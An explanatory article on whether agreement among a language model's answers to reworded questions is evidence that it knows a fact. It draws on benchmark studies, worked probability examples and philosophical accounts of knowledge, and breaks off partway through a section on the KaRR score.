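# Agreement across rewordings as evidence that a language model knows a fact

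## Testing one fact with several wordings

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict missing or upcoming words. They also pick up facts, which people can retrieve by asking a question or leaving a gap for the model to fill. Because the answer can depend on the wording, researchers who want to find out whether a model knows a fact often ask for it several times, rewording the question each time. The model's agreement is the degree to which its answers match, whether or not they are right.

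Suppose a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate a problem with claims about what models know. One could say the model knows the capital, since it gave the right name once and presumably learned it somewhere. One could also say it doesn't, since a person who knew the capital would still name it after a small change in wording. Or perhaps two answers are too few to tell.

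### The LAMA rule

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark called LAMA, which stores most of its facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born-in, Florence. A template turns the fact into a sentence with a gap ("Dante was born in __"), and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. Under the paper's early and much-copied definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly predicts the missing object. The main score counts a prediction as correct when the right word ranks first. LAMA has only one hand-written template for a relation like this, so it doesn't test whether the model would give a different answer to another wording.

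Petroni and colleagues knew that another template might give higher or lower scores. They therefore argued that their scores were a lower bound on what a model knows, and compared this to a database search that fails because the relation is stored under a different name. Taken to its conclusion, this argument leads to the one-wording criterion, by which one correct answer under any wording shows that the model knows the fact. But the scores are a lower bound only if every correct completion comes from a stored fact. Lucky guesses also raise the score, and LAMA provides no way to distinguish them from knowledge.

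A model can get a respectable score on LAMA without any information about the subject of each fact. On the largest part of LAMA, which has 34,039 facts across 41 relations, BERT-large (a model from 2018) ranked the right answer first 32.3% of the time, averaged over relations. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most frequent answer for the relation reached 22.0%. The baseline took its frequencies from the test data, which BERT could not do, so the comparison does not show that two thirds of BERT's correct answers were luck. *BEAR* (2024) points out that for some relations, one answer covers more than half of the cases.

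Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much BERT-large's precision depended on default answers, which a model tends to give to a whole class of questions. They built a second set of facts with the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation was equally common. Precision fell from 30.4% on the original set to 16.5% on the new one. The five most common true answers to a relation covered only 7.8% of the new cases on average, but the model's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its predictions. Some of the fall may be because the new facts were harder, but a further test makes it unlikely that this explains all of it. When the researchers blanked out the subject, leaving something like "__ was born in __", the distribution of answers still correlated above 0.6 with the ordinary predictions in more than half of the relations.

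A model can also guess a right answer from a name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, imagine a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but answers Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. That mistake makes it doubtful that the contestant really knew the first answer. The smaller version of BERT gave the same two answers. When the researchers deleted LAMA questions whose names gave the answer away, the model's score dropped from 29.2% to 20.2%. A variant that received a learned code for each person or thing instead of the spelled-out name dropped only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions were probably not much harder in themselves.

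### Five ways of asking again

A model can get one answer right by luck, so researchers ask more than once. They do this in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they all produce a set of answers to compare.

*Resampling* means asking the identical question several times and letting the answer vary at random. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and a program can draw from those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Ten repeats of the question about Germany's capital may then give Berlin nine times and Hamburg once. Resampling shows how much the answers vary for one wording, but not how the model would answer a different wording.

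*Rewording* a question changes its words but not the fact it asks about. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, turned off the randomness so that any change in the answer had to come from the changed question. They also ran two automatic checks that each rewording still asked for the same thing. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the meaning was the same in 92–98% of them, depending on the dataset. The remaining pairs matter a little, because giving different answers to questions with different meanings is not inconsistent.

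*Changing the format* means switching between sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice, and true-or-false statements. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer, so the model only has to identify it.

*Adding context* means putting text before the question without changing the question itself. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added neutral sentences on the same topic. For a question about which EP (a short record) the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year. The context can also be deliberately misleading. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) placed a wrong word with a question mark, such as "Talk?", at the start of a statement. If this misleading context changes the answer, the cause may be susceptibility to suggestion rather than a gap in what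 the model has stored.

*Asking a related question* tests another fact tied to the original, for example "Berlin is the capital of which country?" Fierro and colleagues question whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. A failure on the related question is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the second fact or fail to connect it to the first.

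*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, drawing eight answers to each question from each model. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right. In the paper's terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name. It *knows* the fact only if it passes four questions without that passage, consisting of two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse one. The strongest models tested, among them GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of the facts unless they first worked through intermediate reasoning. These figures do not isolate the effect of wording, because the test for knowing also includes the reverse questions, which were harder for the models.

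### Four facts in five wordings

The table below shows invented answers to questions about four capitals, each asked in five wordings with randomness off. Five answers form ten pairs, and the last column counts the pairs that match. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) score agreement this way in their ParaRel benchmark, described in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*.

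| Country (true capital) | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Right | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (Tokyo) | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Australia (Canberra) | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Germany (Berlin) | Berlin | Hamburg | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
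| Kazakhstan (Astana) | Almaty | Astana | Almaty | Bishkek | Tashkent | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 |

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is 50% overall (ten of twenty) and 50% in each column. A tester who compared only the column totals would conclude that wording makes no difference to this model, even though switching to wording 2 makes it get Germany wrong and Kazakhstan right.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from small versions of Qwen 3 up to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points between the original questions and the rewordings. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings, and up to 47% received conflicting verdicts. The possible verdicts for factual questions were correct, incorrect and not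 attempted. Two different wrong answers, such as Hamburg and Munich, would both have been marked incorrect and not counted as a conflict, so the answers themselves could have disagreed more often than the verdicts did.

The invented model knows three capitals by the one-wording criterion but only one by the all-wordings criterion, which requires a correct answer to every tested wording. Faghih and colleagues report both counts for real models. They treat the one-wording count as an approximate upper limit on the knowledge a model holds, and the all-wordings count as what it can deliver reliably.

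Confidence is how likely an answer is according to the model's own signals, such as the probability it assigns to "Berlin" in the gap, a stated figure like "90% sure", or the share of resampled answers that say Berlin. It differs from agreement because it can be measured with a single wording, and from accuracy because it can be high for a wrong answer. For example, a model can give Sydney a probability of 0.95. The answer a model produces also may not match its probabilities. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that a model produces its answer piece by piece, and a choice that looks best at one step can lead to a wrong answer even when the right answer as a whole has a higher probability.

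To find out whether a score such as confidence or agreement helps to pick out correct answers, researchers often compute its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(score of correct > score of wrong) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

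For the table, take the commonest answer to each question as the model's final answer. Tokyo and Berlin are correct, with agreement scores of 1.0 and 0.6. Sydney and Almaty are wrong, with scores of 1.0 and 0.1. That makes four pairs to compare:

- Tokyo against Sydney is a tie and counts ½.
- Tokyo against Almaty counts 1.
- Berlin against Sydney counts 0, because the wrong answer has the higher score.
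- Berlin against Almaty counts 1.

The sum is 2.5 out of 4, so the AUROC is 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Australia is a stable error, meaning the model gives the same wrong answer across rewordings. Without it, the AUROC would be 1.

Wu and colleagues found that agreement across rewordings had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 16 models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. On multiple-choice questions in high-school statistics, the average was 0.55, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Confidence that the models stated in words had average AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.50 on the same two tests.

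### What knowing means, and what counts as evidence

People who say that a model knows a fact because its answers agree may be defining knowledge as giving the right answer under every wording. Or they may be treating agreement as a sign of something else that they cannot observe directly.

Agreement alone is not enough to define knowledge, because the answers in the Sydney row agree perfectly but are wrong. The answers must also be right, as the definition used by Calderon and colleagues requires. Under the all-wordings criterion, the model does not know the German capital, but it would count as knowing it if the tester had happened to leave out wording 2. Adding wordings can only shorten the list of known facts. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each wording would pass all five wordings about 77% of the time and all of twenty about 36% of the time. Real answers are not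 independent, so the pass rate would still fall, but usually more slowly. The one-wording criterion has the opposite fault, since each added wording gives the model another chance to be right by luck. Kazakhstan passes because the model answered Astana to one of the five wordings.

A defender of the strict definition can reply that knowing a fact means answering correctly under all reasonable wordings, including untested ones. This position is coherent, but it makes the five tested wordings a sample once again, and the model's answers to them are evidence about how it would answer the others.

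A definition can also treat knowledge as a matter of degree. Gekhman and colleagues define how well a model knows a fact using pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score, averaged over all rewordings of the question. This is similar to AUROC, except that the competing answers all belong to the same fact. Under this definition, a model could know Germany's capital fairly well but not perfectly. In their experiments, they used only one wording per fact to save computation.

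*Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes the second approach and uses inconsistency across rewordings as a practical signal, because it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows something. The strength of this signal depends on how often the answers would match if the model had stored the fact, compared with how often they would match if it were only guessing. Answering "Tokyo" five times is strong evidence if a guessing model tends to scatter its answers, as in the Kazakhstan row, but much weaker evidence if guesses tend to settle on a default answer. In ParaRel, always giving the most common answer for each relation yields 100% agreement and 23% accuracy.

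Actual models can also give consistent answers across rewordings when there is no fact to know. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, filled question templates with made-up names, so no model could have stored facts about them. They kept the predictions that were among the model's top three for at least five rewordings and that some bias, such as the sound of a name, could explain. They collected 9,224 such predictions from Llama 2 13B. Because the researchers were looking for these cases, the number does not measure how common they are in ordinary use.

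## Philosophical accounts of knowledge and lucky guesses

Most philosophers agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge. They disagree about whether the guesser lacks a real belief, a good reason, or the right connection between the belief and the fact. Whether rewording a question can expose a guess depends on which of these is missing.

### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into definitions for language models. They first define belief, saying that a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, for example if it has much more confidence in Berlin than in Hamburg or any other city. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts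 ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreement and 4 or 5 as agreement.

| Account | When a model knows a fact | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | It believes the fact and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It believes the fact, and a source or a line of reasoning supports the belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
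| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | Its "knowledge bank" includes the fact | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | It believes the fact, and only an aim at the truth led it there | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions (Austin) | It probably knows the fact in Sartwell's sense, along with the relevant facts that follow | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

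Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief and excludes lucky guesses by using a strict standard for belief. He writes that "no belief stands in isolation", so someone who blurts out the right answer without holding any related beliefs does not believe it. Rewording tests a small part of this standard. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called Berlin" follow from each other, so a model that believes one has to believe the other. If it completes the second sentence with "Hamburg", it also holds a conflicting belief, because Germany has only one capital. Under this definition, agreement is necessary for knowledge.

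The definition is too strict, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats coherence as a matter of degree and reports that the relationships among a model's beliefs add information beyond correctness and confidence. But guesses can cohere too. A model that guesses from the name Jean Marais that the actor's native language was French may also guess that he came from France and held French citizenship. These answers fit together and would probably stay the same under rewording, even if the model had learned nothing about Marais.

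J. L. Austin's more practical account defines knowledge as belief that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters, and it allows occasional failures. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know that they are by Sartwell's definition. It does know this by Austin's definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is usually true. The model also passed the test for justified true belief, since it gave correct reasons when the researchers asked it to explain step by step.

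Failing the model under Sartwell's definition seems harsh, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs allow for exceptions, as they do when they say that birds fly. Still, the example shows how little rewording covers, since the model could have answered yes to five versions of the opening question without eggs coming up.

Justified true belief, which Plato discussed, is the oldest of the five definitions. For a language model, Fierro and colleagues would accept as justification training text that plainly states the fact, or reasoning that someone has checked. Agreement across rewordings is a poor substitute for either. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a person buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure the news was true. Unlike those copies, five answers from one model can differ, but they all come from the same training.

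Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck. In one version, John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is actually a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the field. John's belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that he knows. If someone asked John in five different ways whether there was a sheep in the field, he would say yes every time.

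Linda Zagzebski responds to such cases by requiring that a knower reach the truth through intellectual virtue and not by accident. This was the most popular definition among the philosophers in the survey, but it is one of the hardest to test by rewording because it concerns how the model arrived at its answer. Fierro and colleagues suggest a partial test, in which a crucial part of the question is removed. If the model still gives the right answer, it was guessing. This would detect a model that answers "French" for every actor, but not one that guesses from the actor's name, because removing the name also removes the basis for the guess.

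Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is basic, so nobody can break it down into belief plus something else. The "knowledge bank" version of this definition for language models was the least popular in the survey, but that may be weak evidence about Williamson's own view, because he holds that people can know only what is true and the version has no such condition. If the bank contained whatever the model outputs, a model that answered first Berlin and then Hamburg would know both. Fierro and colleagues recommend against using the definition in this form. They were not aware of anyone who had found a separate component for knowledge inside a model.

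The survey was small, with roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, who responded to short statements. The statement of Sartwell's view left out the requirement to believe what follows from a belief. The statement of Austin's view used the word "useful", which may have put some people off. Only 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists thought that the language models of the time knew anything. The figures rose to 24% and 55% when the question was whether language models could know things in theory.

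### Nozick's tracking conditions

Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Robert Nozick, but Nozick is better known for a theory that does without justification. In that theory, a person knows something if it meets four conditions:

1. It is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If it were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If circumstances were slightly different and it were still true, the person would still believe it.

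Philosophers often call condition 3 *sensitivity* and condition 4 *adherence*. A belief tracks the fact if it meets both conditions. John's belief about the sheep fails the sensitivity condition, because he would have seen the dog and believed the same thing even if the field had contained no sheep.

The same problem arises for a model that guesses from names. Suppose Jean Marais had grown up speaking Italian but had the same name. A model that learned about Marais from text would probably have learned something different and answered Italian. A model that relied on the name would still answer French under every wording. Researchers cannot distinguish these two models by rewording the question, because rewording leaves the fact unchanged. To test sensitivity directly, they have to change the fact itself, for instance by training copies of a model on different versions of it.

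Sometimes a similar case gives a hint, as BERT's mistake about Daniel Ceccaldi did for its answer about Marais. But that hint came from asking about another person, and more rewordings of the question about Marais would not have provided it.

Rewording has more to do with adherence. A new wording is a small change in circumstances that leaves the fact true, so a model that switches its answer from Berlin to Hamburg seems to fail condition 4. But the condition is about beliefs, and a person who misreads a question can answer wrongly without losing the belief. Nozick also applies the conditions to each method of forming a belief separately. If one wording leads the model to recall the fact and another leads it to guess from a word in the question, it has used two methods, and the failed guess does not show that the recalled answer was luck.

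### What counts as a belief

All of these accounts except Williamson's treat belief as an ingredient of knowledge, so agreement could be a sign of belief even if it can't establish the other ingredients. On a *dispositional* account, believing something means being inclined to speak, act and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Eric Schwitzgebel's version includes inclinations to draw conclusions and to feel surprise. If a person has only some of these inclinations, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they believe it. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a driver has read that a bridge is closed and would say so if asked, but drives towards it anyway.

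If this account is right, agreement across rewordings is more than evidence of belief, because being inclined to answer Berlin however someone asks is part of believing that Berlin is the capital. It is only one part, though, and it involves answers to only a single question. A model that answers Berlin to four wordings and Hamburg to one may be an in-between case, like the driver.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader test of behaviour. If a model acts as though it has a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict its answers to different questions fairly well, whereas no such number will work if its behaviour is incoherent. The study applied this test to screening for chronic kidney disease, the game Werewolf, in which players work out one another's hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments.

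Testing whether a model's answers agree across rewordings depends on a view of how beliefs ought to fit together. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, points out that any behaviour makes sense if an observer attributes strange enough beliefs. If a model answers Berlin to one wording of a question about Germany's capital and Hamburg to another, someone could explain both answers by supposing that the model believes Germany has two capitals. The disagreement counts against belief only if the observer assumes that believers are roughly rational.

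Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models, and look inside the models instead. Their main example of a tool for this is a *probe*, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity as it processes a statement and tries to tell whether the model represents the statement as true. They propose four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

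- *Accuracy:* the beliefs that the probe reads off are mostly true, at least on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence:* they are consistent with one another, stay the same when someone rephrases a statement, and extend to combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading them works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
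- *Use:* the model relies on the representation to produce its output, so altering it changes the answers in the expected way.

Consistency across rewordings comes under coherence. But the coherence criterion applies to the internal representation that the probe reads, and a model could represent a fact the same way under two wordings and still give different answers. Agreement between answers is therefore indirect evidence for one part of coherence. If the answers are also correct, they give some support for accuracy. They give no evidence about uniformity, which requires tests on other subjects, and little about use, which requires changing the representation and observing the effect.

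Even full coherence would not be enough, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, many properties other than truth behave coherently, such as being something that most Westerners believe. A probe could pick up one of these instead of truth. Accuracy alone can mislead in a similar way. In earlier work they tested probes that had done well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

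*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering their internal activity along the direction a probe found reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects. Coherence, the criterion closest to agreement across rewordings, was only moderate.

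### One fact under two descriptions

The philosopher Gottlob Frege gave a reason to think that a person can know a fact and still fail to recognise it in other words. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Frege would say they have the same *reference* but different *senses*, because they present the planet in different ways. A person who hasn't learned that they are the same object can know that the morning star is a planet and, without being irrational, have no idea whether the evening star is.

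The objection is strongest when a new wording requires an extra piece of knowledge. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 for the atomic numbers of 90 chemical elements. All of its answers were right when the question gave the element's symbol, such as He, but only 37.8% were right when it gave the element's row and column in the periodic table. The model may have failed to work out which element the question was about, so the wrong answers don't show that it lacked the atomic numbers. The researchers treated the two versions as separate tasks. A benchmark that counted them as rewordings of one question would underestimate what the model knew.

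The objection is much weaker for "The capital of Germany is" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called", because anyone who understands both can see that they are equivalent. Frege also accepted that different words can express the same sense. So the question is whether the model treats two wordings as equivalent, and Ohmer and colleagues designed their main test around this. They had the model write the paraphrase or translation itself, then compared its answers to the two versions. They tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which newer models have long surpassed, with a low but nonzero randomness setting. They also asked the original question twice to see how much the answers varied by chance.

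The table shows their results for English paraphrases. Correct answers match automatically, so the table leaves out two tasks on which the model was almost always right.

| Question | Accuracy, original wording | Matching answers, same wording twice | Matching answers, original and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number from position | 37.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| Olympic 100 metres medallists | 55.4% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
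| Olympic downhill medallists | 37.6% | 88.9% | 61.5% |
| Writers' years of birth | 76.2% | 87.1% | 82.7% |
| Cities of company headquarters | 78.2% | 97.4% | 91.2% |

Rewording reduced the number of matching answers in all five cases, and by far the most for downhill skiing. The paraphrase there only changed "Who won the bronze medal" to "Please provide the name of the athlete who won the bronze medal". For the women's bronze medal in 1988, the model answered Brigitte Oertli to one wording and Karin Dedler to the other. The two wordings do not seem to present the fact in different ways, so Frege's point does not explain the different answers.

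The downhill figures also show that the model often gave the same wrong answer under both wordings. Its accuracy on the paraphrase was 31.6%, so it can't have been right under both wordings more often than that. Since 61.5% of the answers matched, it must have repeated a wrong answer on at least 29.9% of the questions. Ohmer and colleagues argue that matching wrong answers are better evidence of a shared understanding than matching right ones. A model could learn a correct answer separately from texts in two languages, but it is less likely to pick up the same mistake twice. This argument is stronger for translations than for paraphrases in one language, where a default answer, such as a famous skier's name, could easily appear under both wordings.

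They also found evidence that the model had learned some facts separately in different languages. For example, it did relatively better on questions about Dutch writers in Dutch, and the same pattern held for nearly all the other combinations they tested. They conclude that their test mainly provides negative evidence. Inconsistent answers to versions the model wrote itself show that it failed to connect them, at least while answering, but consistent answers could mean either that it connected the versions or that it learned each one separately.

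Language models may also have a kind of knowledge that differs from ours. In *What Does a Large Language Model Know?*, a lecture at a neuroscience conference, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2024) suggested thinking of a language model as a certain type of mind with a certain type of knowledge, and explored how people can infer that such knowledge exists and how it relates to human knowledge. If the two differ, a failure that would be baffling in a person who knew a fact might be normal in a model that knows it. The idea has some support in Fierro and colleagues' survey, where 33% of philosophers and 44% of computer scientists wanted separate definitions of knowledge for humans and non-humans. But anyone who uses this idea to excuse inconsistent answers has to explain what would count as not knowing. Otherwise, no answer could show that the model lacks knowledge.

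### Belief, knowledge or neither

The arguments best support treating agreement across rewordings as a sign of belief. On a dispositional account, agreement is part of believing. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, it is indirect evidence that a model meets part of one criterion for belief. The belief need not be true or come from anything the model has learned about the particular case. A model that firmly answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, and draws further conclusions from that answer, could count as believing it.

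Agreement across rewordings is defensible as a necessary condition of knowledge only if it is weaker than the all-wordings criterion. It should cover only wordings that the model can recognise as equivalent, and it should allow an occasional slip, since people also slip on things they know. Sartwell's account supports this weaker condition if coherence is a matter of degree, and Nozick's supports it only where the model uses the same method to answer each wording.

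Agreement across rewordings is not sufficient for knowledge under any of the five definitions or under Nozick's conditions, even if every answer is right. Rewording a question can expose a guess only if the guess depends on the wording. John would give the same correct answer about the sheep however the question was worded, and a model that guesses from Jean Marais's name would do the same for questions about him.

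## How far agreement rules out guessing

Matching answers are evidence against guessing only if guesses tend not to match. A short calculation shows how much this matters. A tester might ask a language model many four-option questions, each in five wordings. For each fact, the model either knows it, guesses because it has no information favouring any option, or holds a false belief because it has stored a wrong answer.

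### Knowledge, guessing and false belief

Suppose the model knows 50% of the facts, guesses at 30% and holds false beliefs about 20%. When it knows a fact or holds a false belief, it gives the same answer to all five wordings 90% of the time. When it guesses, it picks one of the four options at random for each wording. Each of the last four guesses has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the first, so all five match with a probability of (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256.

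Bayes' rule then gives the share of each state among the questions with five matching answers:

share after a match = (starting share × chance of a match in that state) ÷ (overall chance of a match)

The overall chance of a match is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.0039 + 0.20 × 0.90, or about 0.631. Knowledge accounts for 71% of this, false belief for 29% and guessing for only 0.2%.

Agreement has almost eliminated guessing as an explanation, but the ratio of knowledge to false belief is still 5 to 2 because both produce matching answers equally often. If false beliefs were less stable than knowledge and produced five matching answers only 60% of the time, for example, the ratio would rise to 7.5 to 2. A tester who has the right answers can check the model's answers against them, and almost all the correct matches would then come from knowledge.

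### When guesses agree

So far we have assumed that the model guesses afresh for each wording. If it instead has a default answer for half of the facts it guesses at, and gives that answer whatever the wording, the chance that five guesses match rises from 0.4% to about 50%.

| State | Starting share | Share after a match, independent guesses | Share after a match, half of guesses from a default |
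|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 50% | 71.3% | 57.6% |
| Guesses | 30% | 0.2% | 19.3% |
| Holds a false belief | 20% | 28.5% | 23.1% |

Five matching answers multiply the odds that the model knows the fact rather than guessing by 230 (0.90 divided by 0.0039) if its guesses are independent, but by only 1.8 if it guesses by repeating a default answer. In the second case, the tester could predict the other four answers from the first, so they add no evidence against that kind of guess.

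Adding wordings makes it less likely that independent guesses all match, but it doesn't filter out default answers, which match however many wordings the tester uses. In the example, guesses will therefore always make up at least 19.2% of the matches. Their share may even rise, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to slip on a fact it knows. If it keeps slipping at the same rate, its answers to twenty wordings will all match for only 66% of the facts it knows, and guesses will make up 25% of all matches.

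Checking the answers also helps less than before. If the default is right a quarter of the time, about 8% of the correct matches are guesses. If it is right half the time, as it can be when one answer dominates a relation, 14% of them are.

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies it to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors in two attempts:

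effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy to make the errors differ did not work.

### Guessing under the two criteria

A model that guesses independently on four wordings of a question, with a 25% chance of being right each time, has a 68% chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.75⁴) and a 0.4% chance of getting all four right (0.25⁴). Guessing would therefore often meet the one-wording criterion for knowing a fact, but almost never the all-wordings criterion.

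If the model always gives a default answer, and that answer is right for a quarter of the facts, both figures become 25%. The all-wordings criterion then lets through 64 times as many guesses as before.

Open questions make lucky guesses rarer because they have more possible answers. Choosing facts that are hard to guess, as Calderon and colleagues did, also reduces them.

### How much guesses agree in practice

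Current models have strong defaults when a question has no single right answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word examples of 96 categories, up to eight times each. When asked to name a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. The top answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so word frequency alone doesn't explain these defaults.

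Many of the defaults also survived a change of wording. When Parikh dropped the instruction to answer in one word, "oak" still came first in 95% of replies, and the share for "rose" fell only from 93% to 85%. Painters were an exception, as Picasso was the most common one-word answer but Vincent van Gogh was the most common without the one-word limit. The tree result shows that a free choice can produce nearly identical answers, but it doesn't prove that a model falls back on a default when it lacks a particular fact.

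Wrong answers to harder questions cluster as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, resampled answers from two Qwen3 models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Two wrong answers to the same question matched 61–65% of the time with the models' reasoning mode off and 74–77% with it on, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. On AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers, wrong answers matched only 10–26% of the time.

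Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to reproduce such clustering by simulation. They measured how many answers matched the most common one in sets of 50 resampled answers from the GPT-4.1 family, using only sets where the most common answer was wrong. A simulation that spread wrong answers evenly over the wrong options produced only 34–55% of the observed agreement. When they instead made some wrong options more likely than others, using fixed probabilities for each question estimated from other sets of answers, the simulation produced 81–93% of the observed agreement on GPQA-Diamond.

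A preference like this could come from a false belief as easily as from a default, so neither study measures guessing on its own. Both studies also used resampling rather than rewording, and a new wording might break up some of the clusters. But their results make it hard to defend the assumption that a model's errors scatter evenly.

Some of a model's preferences among answer options have nothing to do with their content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options in GPQA questions and found that part of the agreement came from the options' position. A tester who rewords a question but keeps the options in the same order would not detect this effect.

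Models can also guess a name because it is famous. In multiple-choice tests where "none of the above" was correct, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that, on average, models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) examined wrong answers to factual questions, including some from ChatGPT. In 40–70% of cases, the model named something more popular than the right answer, but a random wrong answer would often be more popular too, which weakens this evidence. The finding more relevant to rewording is that 20–40% of the wrong answers appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. That association remains when the question is reworded, so it could lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer.

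Rewording is better at exposing default answers that depend on the question's wording. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) measured these defaults in a gap-filling model by replacing the subject of each template with meaningless text. In templates about what kind of thing something is, "science" had an average probability of 8.3%, but 52.8% in the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". A tester who used only that template could mistake the default for knowledge, and other wordings would expose the mistake.

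The wording that produces the most correct answers isn't necessarily the best test. Cao and colleagues asked BERT-large where people had worked. The model was right 11.0% of the time with the template "x used to work in y" and 40.3% of the time with "x was born in y", although the second template asks about birthplace. When the subject was left blank, the answers the model favoured with the second template were much closer to those in the test set than the answers it favoured with the first.

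### KaRR's correction for default answers

In 2023, Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, proposed a score called KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio) that tries to subtract what a model would have answered anyway. It combines two ratios. For the fact that Shakespeare's occupation was playwright, they are:

relation ratio = P(playwright | Shakespeare, occupation) ÷ P(playwright | Shakespeare)

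subject ratio = P(playwright | Shakespeare, occupation) ÷ P(playwright | occupation)

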